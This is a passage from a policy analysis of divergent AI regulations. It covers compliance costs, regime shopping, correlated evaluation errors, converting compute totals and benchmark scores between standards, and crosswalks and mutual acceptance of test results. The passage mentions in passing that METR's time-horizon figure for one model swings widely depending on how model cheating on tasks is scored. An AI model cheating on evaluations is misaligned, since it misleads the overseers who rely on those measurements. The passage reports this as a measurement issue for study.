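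Falling prices help evaluators less than they help customers. A customer can switch to a newer model that does the same work for less, but a regulator has to test the particular model on the market. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of a developer changing a proprietary model's price after release.

The September 2026 runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a second harness can add to the cost of testing. Across all six effort settings, the runs cost about $240,200 with the Standard harness and $118,300 with the Provider Adapter, or $358,500 in total. That is a small sum for OpenAI, but it could pay a few researchers at a university for a year.

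### Who pays

Large developers spend the most on compliance in total but the least relative to their size. The Future Society estimates that the compliance share is 19 times as large for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as for one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, a 2026 commentary in Fortune, argues that big companies can afford lawyers for every jurisdiction and startups cannot. CEIMIA's *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, the policy brief accompanying the report by Faveri and colleagues, adds that large firms can turn their compliance systems into a lasting competitive advantage.

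These arguments apply better to laws on hiring or lending software than to frontier AI rules. The heaviest duties in the US state laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The EU has no such exemption, but The Future Society estimated the investment behind a 10²⁵ FLOP model at about €234 million in 2023. Few startups have that much to spend, and those that do can probably also afford a compliance officer.

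Small evaluators are more exposed to costs and legal penalties. Gundlach and colleagues argue that independent benchmarking has become prohibitively expensive for academics, and that private firms such as Artificial Analysis have taken over much of the work but publish only part of their data. CSIS warns that Illinois's duties and penalties for outside auditors could discourage independent researchers from offering their services. Developers would then have fewer auditors to choose from, and those remaining could charge more.

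Duplicate AI regimes also take up government staff time, although there seems to be no public estimate of how much. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that parallel bodies must each hire machine-learning experts, who are in high demand. They also warn that poorer states and civil-society groups cannot afford to attend every forum.

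A country with no testing capacity has to rely on other people's results. If one foreign institute reports that a model is safe and another reports that it is dangerous, the country's regulator cannot rerun the tests to find out which is right. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* recommends that such countries adopt international technical standards instead of building their own systems. This would save them money, but they would inherit any errors in those standards.

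### Choosing the easiest regime

In a United Nations University essay, Tshilidzi Marwala compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking further along the coast. He expects some developers to move to countries with weaker safety rules, and fears that avoiding stricter rules will become a competitive advantage. He names no company that has moved for this reason.

A frontier developer would gain little by moving, because the EU's duties apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. To avoid them, a developer has to give up European customers, delay the European release, or keep the model for internal use. The last option does not remove all oversight, since New York will require large developers to report on catastrophic risks from internal use.

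Developers can also take advantage of unclear rules without moving. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguous counting rules create loopholes, including distillation. A developer might likewise submit the evaluation with the most favourable harness if the law leaves that choice open. These practices are hard to punish because they don't require a false statement.

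Companies and governments also choose where the rules get written. Cihon and colleagues describe how rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property from the UN's trade and development body to another UN agency and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of poorer countries. They say the most powerful participants have usually been the most successful at choosing the forum. But they also describe a case where having several forums helped, because the new one was stricter than the old. Campaigners against landmines left a slow negotiation and obtained a ban through a separate treaty.

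### The case for more than one regime

Some writers think governments should stop trying to agree on a single system. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that the companies that learn to work under incompatible rules will shape AI's future. Its examples are AI systems in banks, hospitals and city governments, where local rules may suit differing local needs. The argument is weaker for frontier evaluations, because a model that can help build a biological weapon is as dangerous in one jurisdiction as in another.

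Cihon and colleagues give reasons that apply more directly to frontier models. International institutions take a long time to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. If governments had begun negotiating a global evaluation standard in 2023 and kept to that timetable, it would take effect in 2034. A single body also gives lobbyists a single target, although powerful companies can afford to lobby several. Cihon and colleagues also warn of "a fate worse than fragmentation", in which a central institution turns out badly and may block better ones.

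A single standard for AI evaluations could lock in a bad method. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. If a treaty had fixed one scoring rule in advance, every government would now have the same figure, but it might not be a good one.

Comparing rival methods can also reveal faults in each. OpenAI's own runs of Sol on ARC-AGI-3 drew attention to the reasoning that the official harness discarded. With only one harness, readers might have attributed a limit of the test to the model.

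CSIS makes a related argument for letting US states experiment. Legislators in New York and California considered requiring third-party evaluation but dropped it, while Illinois adopted compulsory audits. So far, these experiments mostly show which rules can pass a legislature. They will make it hard to tell which rules prevent harm, because the same few developers operate in all three states. If Illinois audits a company, its conduct may improve everywhere, so California will not be a clean comparison.

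Experimentation with different standards also ends early if everyone copies the first one that succeeds. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect" after California settled on the final text of SB 53, which New York and a Massachusetts bill then followed closely. It finds that all nine frameworks share four duties (assessing risks, reducing them, writing a safety framework and publishing it) but differ in which models and harms they cover.

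In 2020, Cihon and colleagues left open whether separate AI regimes would coordinate without a central body and recommended monitoring them for conflicts and gaps. The CSIS comparison suggests that they have partly coordinated. CEIMIA is more worried about waiting, because standards may diverge so much that companies must rebuild their systems at great expense, or that the standards can no longer be reconciled. The disagreement is largely about timing. Trade rules eventually converged in the World Trade Organization, but Cihon and colleagues note that this took decades, and companies are building their compliance systems now.

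### What a second test catches

Cihon and colleagues observe that a set of parallel institutions fails completely only if all of them fail at once. The same is true of tests. Suppose two tests each miss a dangerous capability 20% of the time and wrongly fail 10% of safe models. If their errors are independent and a model must pass both, a dangerous model gets through only when both tests miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. But requiring both tests also rejects 1 − 0.9² = 19% of safe models, up from 10% with one test.

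If passing either test is enough, a dangerous model gets through unless both tests catch it, so 1 − 0.8² = 36% of dangerous models get through, compared with 20% for a single test. Regime shopping weakens protection in this way. A developer that could take five such tests and submit the best result would get a dangerous model through 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time.

Assuming independence could overstate how much a second test helps catch dangerous models if the two tests share a flaw. If the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss the same dangerous model is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the tests always miss the same models. The table uses the same correlation for errors on safe models.

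| Correlation | Dangerous models that pass, both tests required | Dangerous models that pass, either test enough | Safe models that fail, both tests required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 36% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 32% | 16.75% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 28% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 10% |

If the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.5 among dangerous models, adding the second test cuts the share of those models that pass from 20% to 12%, half the improvement an independent test would give. If the correlation is 1, the second test adds cost but catches no more dangerous models.

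Whether a second test is worth the money also depends on how many models are dangerous. Suppose 5 out of 100 models are dangerous. Requiring an independent second test for all 100 stops another 0.8 dangerous models on average and wrongly fails about 8.6 more safe ones. At The Future Society's figure of €410,000 per external evaluation, the second round costs €41 million, or about €51 million for each additional dangerous model it stops. A correlation of 0.5 between the two tests doubles that to €103 million. Both amounts look reasonable beside the $1 billion in damage that US state laws treat as catastrophic, although they leave out the cost of holding back safe models. If only one model in 1,000 is dangerous, the cost per additional dangerous model stopped rises to about €2.6 billion with independent tests, which is much harder to justify.

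Nobody seems to have measured how strongly errors in frontier evaluations correlate, but there are reasons to expect substantial overlap. Evaluators reuse public benchmarks and so repeat their scoring mistakes. In the government institutes' third joint exercise, Singapore used its own software to run the main fraud and privacy tests for all participants. CSIS notes that many of the same experts and companies advised on both the European and the American rules, so the two regimes may have the same blind spots.

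Efforts to make results comparable can therefore make a second test less useful. If two institutes adopt the same tasks and harness, their scores will agree more often, including when both are wrong. Regulators could avoid much of this problem by sharing deadlines and report formats while their evaluators write separate tasks and build separate harnesses. A second rule for counting compute may cover models that the first leaves out, but it does little to expose arithmetic mistakes. Comparing the hardware-based estimate with the architecture-based one is a better check.

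## Can a number produced under one standard be converted into another?

A compute total can be converted if the developer recorded how much compute each activity used. Without that breakdown, nobody can work out what the total would be under a different counting rule. Test scores are harder to convert because they can't be recalculated from a breakdown in this way. Evaluators have to estimate how two tests relate by comparing the scores of models evaluated on both.

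### Itemised compute records

Casper and colleagues propose that developers file an itemised report, similar to the accounts companies send to financial regulators. Each activity in data curation, pre-training, fine-tuning or testing would have its own entry with six parts: a description, any use of open resources, whether the work served only to reduce risk, the reasons for any estimates, the calculation, and the resulting cost and compute.

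The questions about open resources and risk reduction reflect the exemptions they would allow. Otherwise, they would count all the compute a developer uses on the way to the final system, including teacher models, recomputation and abandoned experiments. No current law counts that much, but a broad record is the best starting point for conversion because a regulator can subtract entries its rule excludes but cannot add entries that nobody recorded. For the training run worked through earlier, four entries would be enough to reproduce every total, from 6.8 × 10²⁵ to 2.68 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

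The six parts don't cover everything that other rules ask about, however. A record meant for several regimes would also need answers to questions like these:

| Question about the activity | Rule that depends on the answer |
|---|---|
| Can anyone access the synthetic data it produced? | EU guidelines |
| Could another model reuse that data? | Erben and colleagues |
| Did the developer discard all the results or only some? | EU guidelines |
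| How many operations were recomputation? | EU guidelines, Frontier Model Forum |

Erben and colleagues list the documents that would let a regulator check each entry. Developers would keep records of the cluster specifications for each training phase, chip utilisation, training time, the model's architecture and the assumptions behind the estimate. Ideally, they would also supply a formula for each phase and link it to these documents.

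Details such as how many parameters were frozen can change a compute total considerably. Suppose a developer adds image understanding to a model with 10¹¹ parameters by training a fifth of them and freezing the rest. Over 10¹³ tokens, the usual formula, which counts six operations per parameter per token, gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But a frozen parameter takes only about four operations per token, so the correct figure is about 4.4 × 10²⁴. A regulator who knows only the parameter and token counts would overstate the compute by more than a third.

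To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together use less than 20% of the total compute. This makes conversion less certain. If the listed entries add up to 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total could be almost 8.5 × 10²⁵ ÷ 0.8, or about 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Any listed sum between 8 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP would leave open whether the model exceeds the threshold in the US state laws.

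The study is also inconsistent about how to combine the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates. Its main text recommends the geometric mean, but its annex recommends the harmonic mean (two divided by the sum of the reciprocals). If the estimates are 7.3 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁶, the geometric mean is 1.01 × 10²⁶, which is above 10²⁶, and the harmonic mean is 9.6 × 10²⁵, which is below it. Developers should therefore report both estimates, not just their average, so that each regulator can apply its own rule.

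### Checking the breakdown

A breakdown is harder to verify than a total. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the developer's two estimates and deriving a third from energy use. They would treat a disagreement of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. This check could catch a large omission, but not a developer that moves 10% of its compute from an entry that counts to one that doesn't.

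Cloud companies' billing records could give an independent upper limit on the compute. A developer could still evade this check by splitting its work among several companies. Also, about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, where EU regulators may need help from other governments.

Software can also infer what a cluster is doing from its power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy when the customer cooperates, but that nobody has tested them systematically against customers who disguise their work. Even a correct result wouldn't show whether the training belonged to the final model or to an abandoned experiment.

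Chips that securely count their own operations are further off. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but they are meant for debugging, and a determined developer could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. Secure metering would make the total more trustworthy, but developers would still have to say what each operation was for.

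Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators use hardware-based measurement, which produces the figures that are easiest to verify. Those figures are also the hardest to convert to another standard, because only the architecture-based method can separate one technique from another.

### What a 30% margin can prove

Even if two rules count exactly the same work, the reported total is still an estimate, and the EU accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. If a developer reports R and its judgement of the margin is correct, the true total T lies in this range:

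0.7R ≤ T ≤ 1.3R

If the reported total R is below about 7.7 × 10²⁵, then 1.3R < 10²⁶ and the true total is certainly below 10²⁶. If R is above about 1.43 × 10²⁶, then 0.7R > 10²⁶ and the true total is certainly above 10²⁶. If R is between those values, the true total could be on either side of 10²⁶.

| Reported total | Lowest true total | Highest true total | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
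| 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 8.6 × 10²⁵ | Below |
| 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.17 × 10²⁶ | Unsettled |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 8.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.56 × 10²⁶ | Unsettled |
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | 1.95 × 10²⁶ | Above |

The first row uses Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. If OpenAI reported that figure to the EU, and the state laws counted the same work, the model would be below the state threshold.

If the 30% were a percentage of the true total instead of the reported one, reports from 7 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶ would be inconclusive. That range includes a report of 7.5 × 10²⁵, which under the EU's wording is enough to show that the model is below 10²⁶. A smaller margin would narrow the inconclusive range more than a change of wording. With a 5% margin, only reports between about 9.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.05 × 10²⁶ would be inconclusive.

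Even when two standards count compute differently, a total calculated under one can sometimes be enough to show that a model is below the other's threshold. The EU counts compute used to generate private synthetic data, which California's SB 53 may not. A model well below 10²⁶ on the EU's count should therefore also be below California's 10²⁶ threshold, unless SB 53 counts work that the EU excludes, such as training reward models. But an EU total well above 10²⁶ doesn't prove that the model exceeds California's threshold, because some of the compute may have gone into generating synthetic data. To find out, the developer would need a breakdown that separates that compute from the rest.

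### Equating, concordance and prediction

School and university examiners have been converting scores between tests for much longer than AI evaluators have. Robert Mislevy's *Linking Educational Assessments* (1992) and Robert Linn's *Linking Results of Distinct Assessments* (1993) distinguish several kinds of link according to how much two tests have in common.

Equating is the strongest form of conversion. Examiners use it for different editions of the same exam, so that a student who sits a slightly harder edition is not at a disadvantage. After equating, scores from the two editions are interchangeable.

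Concordance is a weaker link between tests that measure similar things but are designed differently, such as the SAT and the ACT, the two main US college entrance exams. The usual method matches scores that the same share of students reach. If 10% of a group score above 1,350 on one test and 10% score above 29 on the other, those two scores are paired. They represent a similar rank in the group, but a particular student might do much better on one test than on the other.

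Prediction, which is weaker still, estimates a score on one test from a score on another. It works to some degree whenever the two scores are correlated, even if the tests measure different things.

Neil Dorans and Paul Holland set out five conditions for equating two tests in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (2000). The tests must measure the same construct (the underlying ability) and be equally reliable. The conversion must be symmetric, so that converting a score and then converting back gives the original score. It must also be equitable, so that test-takers have no reason to prefer one test, and it must be the same for every group of test-takers, which is called population invariance.

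Tests of different lengths usually fail the reliability condition. If a model's true success rate is 50% and the pass mark is 60%, the model has about a 10% chance of passing a test of 50 independent tasks and practically no chance of passing one of 2,000. A developer with a weak model would prefer the short test, so the conversion would not be equitable either.

Prediction fails the symmetry condition. If two tests have a correlation of 0.8, the best linear prediction for a model 2 standard deviations above average on the first test is 1.6 standard deviations above average on the second. Predicting back from 1.6 gives 1.28 on the first. A regulator who used a prediction formula as a conversion table would move strong models' scores closer to the average with each conversion.

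### Placing many benchmarks on one scale

Most AI models have been tested on only some of the available benchmarks, so building a separate conversion table for every pair of benchmarks is impractical. Item response theory, another method from educational testing, avoids the need for these tables. It assumes that each test-taker has a hidden, or latent, ability, that each question has a difficulty on the same scale, and that the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two. Researchers can then compare two people who answered different questions, provided enough others answered questions from both sets.

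Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply a similar model to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The study, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, uses this formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b determines how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

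Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, and benchmark B has a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 4. A model scores 73% on A. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, its capability C must satisfy 2(C − 2) = 1, so C is 2.5. On B, the formula predicts σ(4 × (2.5 − 3)) = σ(−2), or about 12%. In reverse, a score of 12% on B gives a capability of 2.5 and therefore 73% on A.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The researchers set the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

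The formula was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Models with three or fewer scores were left out. On average, the formula explains 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on benchmarks with more than 25. These percentages were calculated on the same scores used to fit the formula, so they are likely to overstate its accuracy on new ones.

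A stricter check used METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for a prediction from GPQA Diamond, a science test, on its own. The resulting formula, in minutes, is:

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The table compares this formula's results with the old measurements that METR lists in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

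| Model | Capability | Converted time horizon | Measured time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 109 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 86 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 5.4 minutes |

The conversion is almost exact for Grok 4 but predicts only half of Claude Opus 4's measured time horizon. The data used to fit the formula probably included some of these models, and the reasoning settings may differ between the two sources. But the type of task likely helps explain the error for Claude. In the study, recent Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. METR's tasks are mostly software work, which would favour Claude.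 The conversion lacks population invariance because its accuracy depends on which company's models it is applied to.

A single capability number cannot represent such differences. Epoch AI analyzed much the same data and found a second pattern in the scores, strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, which it named "Claudiness". A scale with two or more dimensions could reduce the error, but it would need more scores per model.

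A single number may be good enough for research on trends, but it seems a poor basis for a legal pass mark. Ho and colleagues place the ten most capable models within about 0.2 units of each other, and by the formula above, a gap of 0.2 roughly doubles the time horizon. The estimates may also change whenever someone adds benchmarks or models, so a developer could pass or fail because of new data about other companies' models. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight.

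### What breaks a link

The most basic requirement for conversion is that enough models have been tested under both standards. Of the 38 benchmarks in the study, 20 had fewer than five models in common with METR's data, too few to test how well they predict time horizons. The government institutes kept the two models in their third joint exercise anonymous, so outsiders cannot link its fraud and privacy scores to any other benchmark. Naming one or two older public models would have solved this with little harm to anyone.

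Links also become unreliable when a test becomes too easy. On benchmark A above, a rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.02 units of capability, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.35. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, so the first gain represents about two weeks of progress and the second almost eight months. A few faulty questions could easily change a score by one point. When a test is so hard that nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores provide little information about its difficulty. The researchers think this causes their method to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

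Two sets of scores on the same tasks may not be convertible if they come from different harnesses. For example, GPT-6 Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, need separate entries in any conversion table. Many of the scores that Ho and colleagues collected from outside sources were produced with different harnesses, and the formula does not account for this.

A capability score can't be converted into a safety score because the two tests measure different things. A developer can raise a model's safety score by training it to refuse more requests, or by putting a filter in front of it, without changing what the underlying model can do. Even if the two scores were correlated across today's models, the next safety update could change the relationship.

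### METR's two test suites

The safest way to compare scores from an old test with scores from a new one is to run the same models on both. METR did this in January 2026, when it replaced its first set of tasks with a larger one called Time Horizon 1.1. It revised 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, so the total rose from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

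METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. For some models, it published results that help to separate the two changes:

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | Not reported | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 5 minutes |
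| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | Not reported | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | 320 minutes |

No single factor converts time horizons measured under the old standard into those measured under the new one. Opus 4.5's time horizon rose 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. GPT-5's rose 55%, while that of the older GPT-4 fell 57%.

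A curve does somewhat better. If the oldest and newest models in the table serve as anchors, a straight line between them on logarithmic scales gives this formula, in minutes:

new time horizon = 3.6 × (old time horizon ÷ 8.5)^1.27

For GPT-5, the conversion predicts a time horizon of about 125 minutes, but METR measured 214. The true error may be smaller, since the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's new result runs from 117 to 480 minutes. Still, converting the old result instead of running GPT-5 again would have given a time horizon 42% shorter than the one METR reported.

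METR remeasured only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the rest were no longer available, and others would have needed major changes to the testing software. To extend the new series back to 2019, METR kept the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The combined series has almost the same doubling time as the old one, about 196 days. But for models released since 2023, where METR could compare the two suites more directly, the doubling time is 131 days under the new suite and 165 under the old.

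### Recalculating METR's results

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. It estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve for the chance of success:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure used to include a penalty that made every curve too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing the penalty lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 predates this correction, so it isn't directly comparable with results METR published after 3 March.

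This conversion required no new tests because METR had saved every model's results and could refit the curves. Outsiders can do the same because METR publishes its data and code. A change in the analysis is therefore much easier to undo than a change in the tasks, as long as the evaluator keeps the detailed results.

The same records allow conversion between levels of reliability. METR's headline figure is for a 50% success rate, but a company that wants dependable work may care more about an 80% success rate. The formula is:

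80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A 12-hour time horizon at 50% reliability becomes 3 hours at 80% if β is 1, but only 71 minutes if β is 0.6. A reader who knows the 50% figure but not β cannot make the conversion.

Other reasonable choices would change the results more than the correction did. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate is 11 hours 59 minutes with all tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks METR has made public. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the gap arises mainly because a few tasks can change the estimate a lot.

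The choice of curve can also lower a model's time horizon when its results improve. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% success at a shorter task length. A small difference between two time horizons is therefore weak evidence about which model is more capable.

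METR will probably have to change its tasks again soon. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the new suite "nearly saturated", and since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The strongest models will therefore be poor anchors for linking this suite to the next. METR will have to use weaker models and assume that the relationship between the suites holds for stronger ones, although it did not hold neatly last time.

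## Can one authority accept work done under another's rules?

An authority can rely on another's work in four main ways, which differ in how much of its own judgement it gives up. The weakest is a crosswalk, which only shows where two sets of requirements overlap. The strongest is legal equivalence, under which obeying one authority's rule also counts as obeying the other's. AI regulators can already consult several crosswalks, but the stronger mechanisms barely exist for AI.

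| Mechanism | Who decides | What they compare | If the other side changes its rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | Its authors, who can only advise | The wording of the requirements | The table is out of date until someone revises it |
| Accredited test data | An accreditation body approves the laboratory; each regulator judges the result | The laboratory's competence | Data from a new test may not answer the accepting regulator's question |
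| Mutual recognition | Both governments, by agreement | The competence of each other's certifiers or inspectors | Certifiers must learn the new rule, and either side can suspend the agreement |
| Legal equivalence | The accepting authority alone | Whether the two rules achieve the same result | The authority reassesses and may withdraw its decision |

### Crosswalks

The best-known AI crosswalks connect three voluntary frameworks. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. AI Verify, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is a testing framework with software tools, built around 11 principles such as fairness and robustness. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for a company's AI management system, and a company can hire an auditor to certify that it complies. NIST and the Singaporean authority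 published a crosswalk between their frameworks in October 2023, and others link each framework to ISO/IEC 42001.

On fairness, NIST asks organisations to evaluate bias and document the results. Singapore's AI Verify supplies software to measure bias, and ISO/IEC 42001 calls for an assessment of how a system affects individuals and groups. A crosswalk can list all three in the same row. A company that has run the AI Verify test can reuse the result in its NIST documentation, but a company with an ISO certificate may have no measurement to reuse.

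These crosswalks do not bind any regulator. The European Commission says only that its AI Office "may take into account" whether a provider has implemented relevant technical standards. A legislature can give a framework more weight by naming it in a statute. Texas's AI law offers a defence to companies that discover a violation through internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. A company that follows the ISO standard could show a Texas court a crosswalk as evidence, but the judge would not have to follow it.

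Crosswalks also go out of date. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck matches the two state laws line by line and finds their framework requirements largely identical. California asks developers how they "approach" each task and New York asks how they "handle" it, a difference she thinks may not matter in practice. But her chart also lists a New York requirement for "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk before an incident counts. That phrase comes from the original law and is not in the amended definition of an incident. A developer that relied on the chart might fail to report an incident.

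*Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers give each AI system a machine-readable "nutrition label" with standard entries for bias, energy use and data provenance. Software could compare the labels, and each government would apply its own thresholds to the entries. The paper's precedent is the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, which spread without a treaty because the US government began to require it from suppliers.

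They also draw on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which many companies use ISO 27001, an information-security standard, to help implement. They concede that the comparison has limits, since ISO 27001 covers a company's procedures, while an AI label has to describe how a model behaves, which can change with a new kind of prompt.

But a common format would not make the entries comparable. Developers would have to report at least one overall measure of fairness and one for subgroups, but they could choose which. Suppose 60% of job applicants from one group and 40% from another are qualified, and a hiring tool selects exactly the qualified applicants. The tool satisfies equalised odds, which compares error rates between groups. Its disparate impact ratio, which compares selection rates, is 0.67, a sign of possible discrimination. Two developers with identical tools could therefore report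 different measures.

The label's three main entries also leave out compute totals and tests of dangerous capabilities, which frontier AI rules depend on. The energy entry could at least provide a rough check on compute. An H100 chip that draws 700 watts and runs at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 5.7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. At that rate, the chips alone would use about 49 million kilowatt-hours to perform 10²⁶ operations.

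### The EU's gap analysis

A developer that has not signed the EU's code of practice may have to work out for itself how its measures correspond to the code's. The Commission suggests that it explain its compliance through a gap analysis comparing the two.

Suppose a developer tries to meet the code using the safety framework it wrote for California. The code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, which California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. That definition covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, while the code also covers models that help human attackers. The developer would have to fill both gaps or explain why its existing work is enough. It would also have to report a death within 10 days instead of the 15 California allows.

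The Commission also warns that developers who don't sign the code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the code, and it may reduce a fine because of commitments they have carried out. When Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed but Meta had not. A developer can also sign only some chapters, but it must then show by other means that it meets the duties in the rest. xAI did this in 2025, signing only the chapter on safety and security.

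A gap analysis gives the developer no lasting approval. It goes out of date if the code changes, and when a harmonised standard replaces the code, the developer will have to either compare its measures with the standard or adopt it. Adopting the standard would give the developer a legal presumption of conformity, which the Commission says adherence to the code does not provide.

### Test data from accredited laboratories

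A regulator can more easily use a foreign test report if someone it trusts has checked the laboratory. Accreditation bodies check, usually against the standard ISO/IEC 17025, that a laboratory is competent to perform particular tests. National accreditation bodies also review each other, so a regulator can rely on laboratories that nobody in its own country has inspected.

Chemical regulators have used a similar system since 1981. Members of the OECD must accept each other's safety data if the laboratory followed the organisation's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. They can still draw their own conclusions from the data, so one government can ban a pesticide that another approves on the basis of the same study.

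A similar rule for AI would let each government keep setting its own threshold. If a model completed 30% of the tasks in a cyberattack test, one regulator could judge this too dangerous and another could accept it, and neither would have to repeat the test. A regulator could also lower its threshold later and apply it to the old result.

AI evaluators have no equivalent of the OECD's test guidelines. Accredited firms certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for those firms. But the firms examine a company's procedures, so their certificates contain no test scores that a regulator could reuse. The International Network's joint tests have compared methods without committing any member to accept another's results. The Commission says it may develop a common approach for external evaluators if their methods remain inconsistent.

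Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, proposes that every evaluation come with a standard summary of the model version, the evaluator's access, the elicitation methods, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the evaluation met its own threshold without commissioning another. Evaluators could still use different methods, because only the summary would be standard.

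Christoph also wants the Commission to endorse minimum conditions for evaluators, based on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that covers independence, access and transparency. Few organisations are qualified to evaluate, but new ones could gain accreditation within six months. If five regulators each required a separate external evaluation at The Future Society's estimate of €410,000, the developer would pay €2.05 million. If all five accepted the first evaluation, the developer would save €1.64 million, but regulators would lose the chance to catch in a second test what the first one missed.

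The summary needs more detail to prevent the kind of misunderstandings that have already occurred. Evaluators could complete Christoph's list for GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores without naming the harness, unless they counted it as part of elicitation. The list also has no entry for scoring rules, such as METR's treatment of cheating. If it had entries for the harness and scoring rules, a foreign regulator could at least tell which result was relevant to its question, though it might still need a new test if neither was.

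Accepting another authority's evaluation is harder when the test questions are secret. Evaluators have good reason to keep questions about biological weapons private, but a foreign regulator that cannot see them cannot tell whether they were difficult enough. An accreditation body could send inspectors with security clearances to check the test and report only whether it was sound. Allies might accept that report, but a government that suspected the evaluator's country of protecting its own AI companies probably would not.

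Some governments may not want foreign test results even if they trust them. Christoph expects countries with their own AI ambitions to prefer domestic testing, even when it costs more, because it builds expertise.

### Mutual recognition and the 1998 agreement

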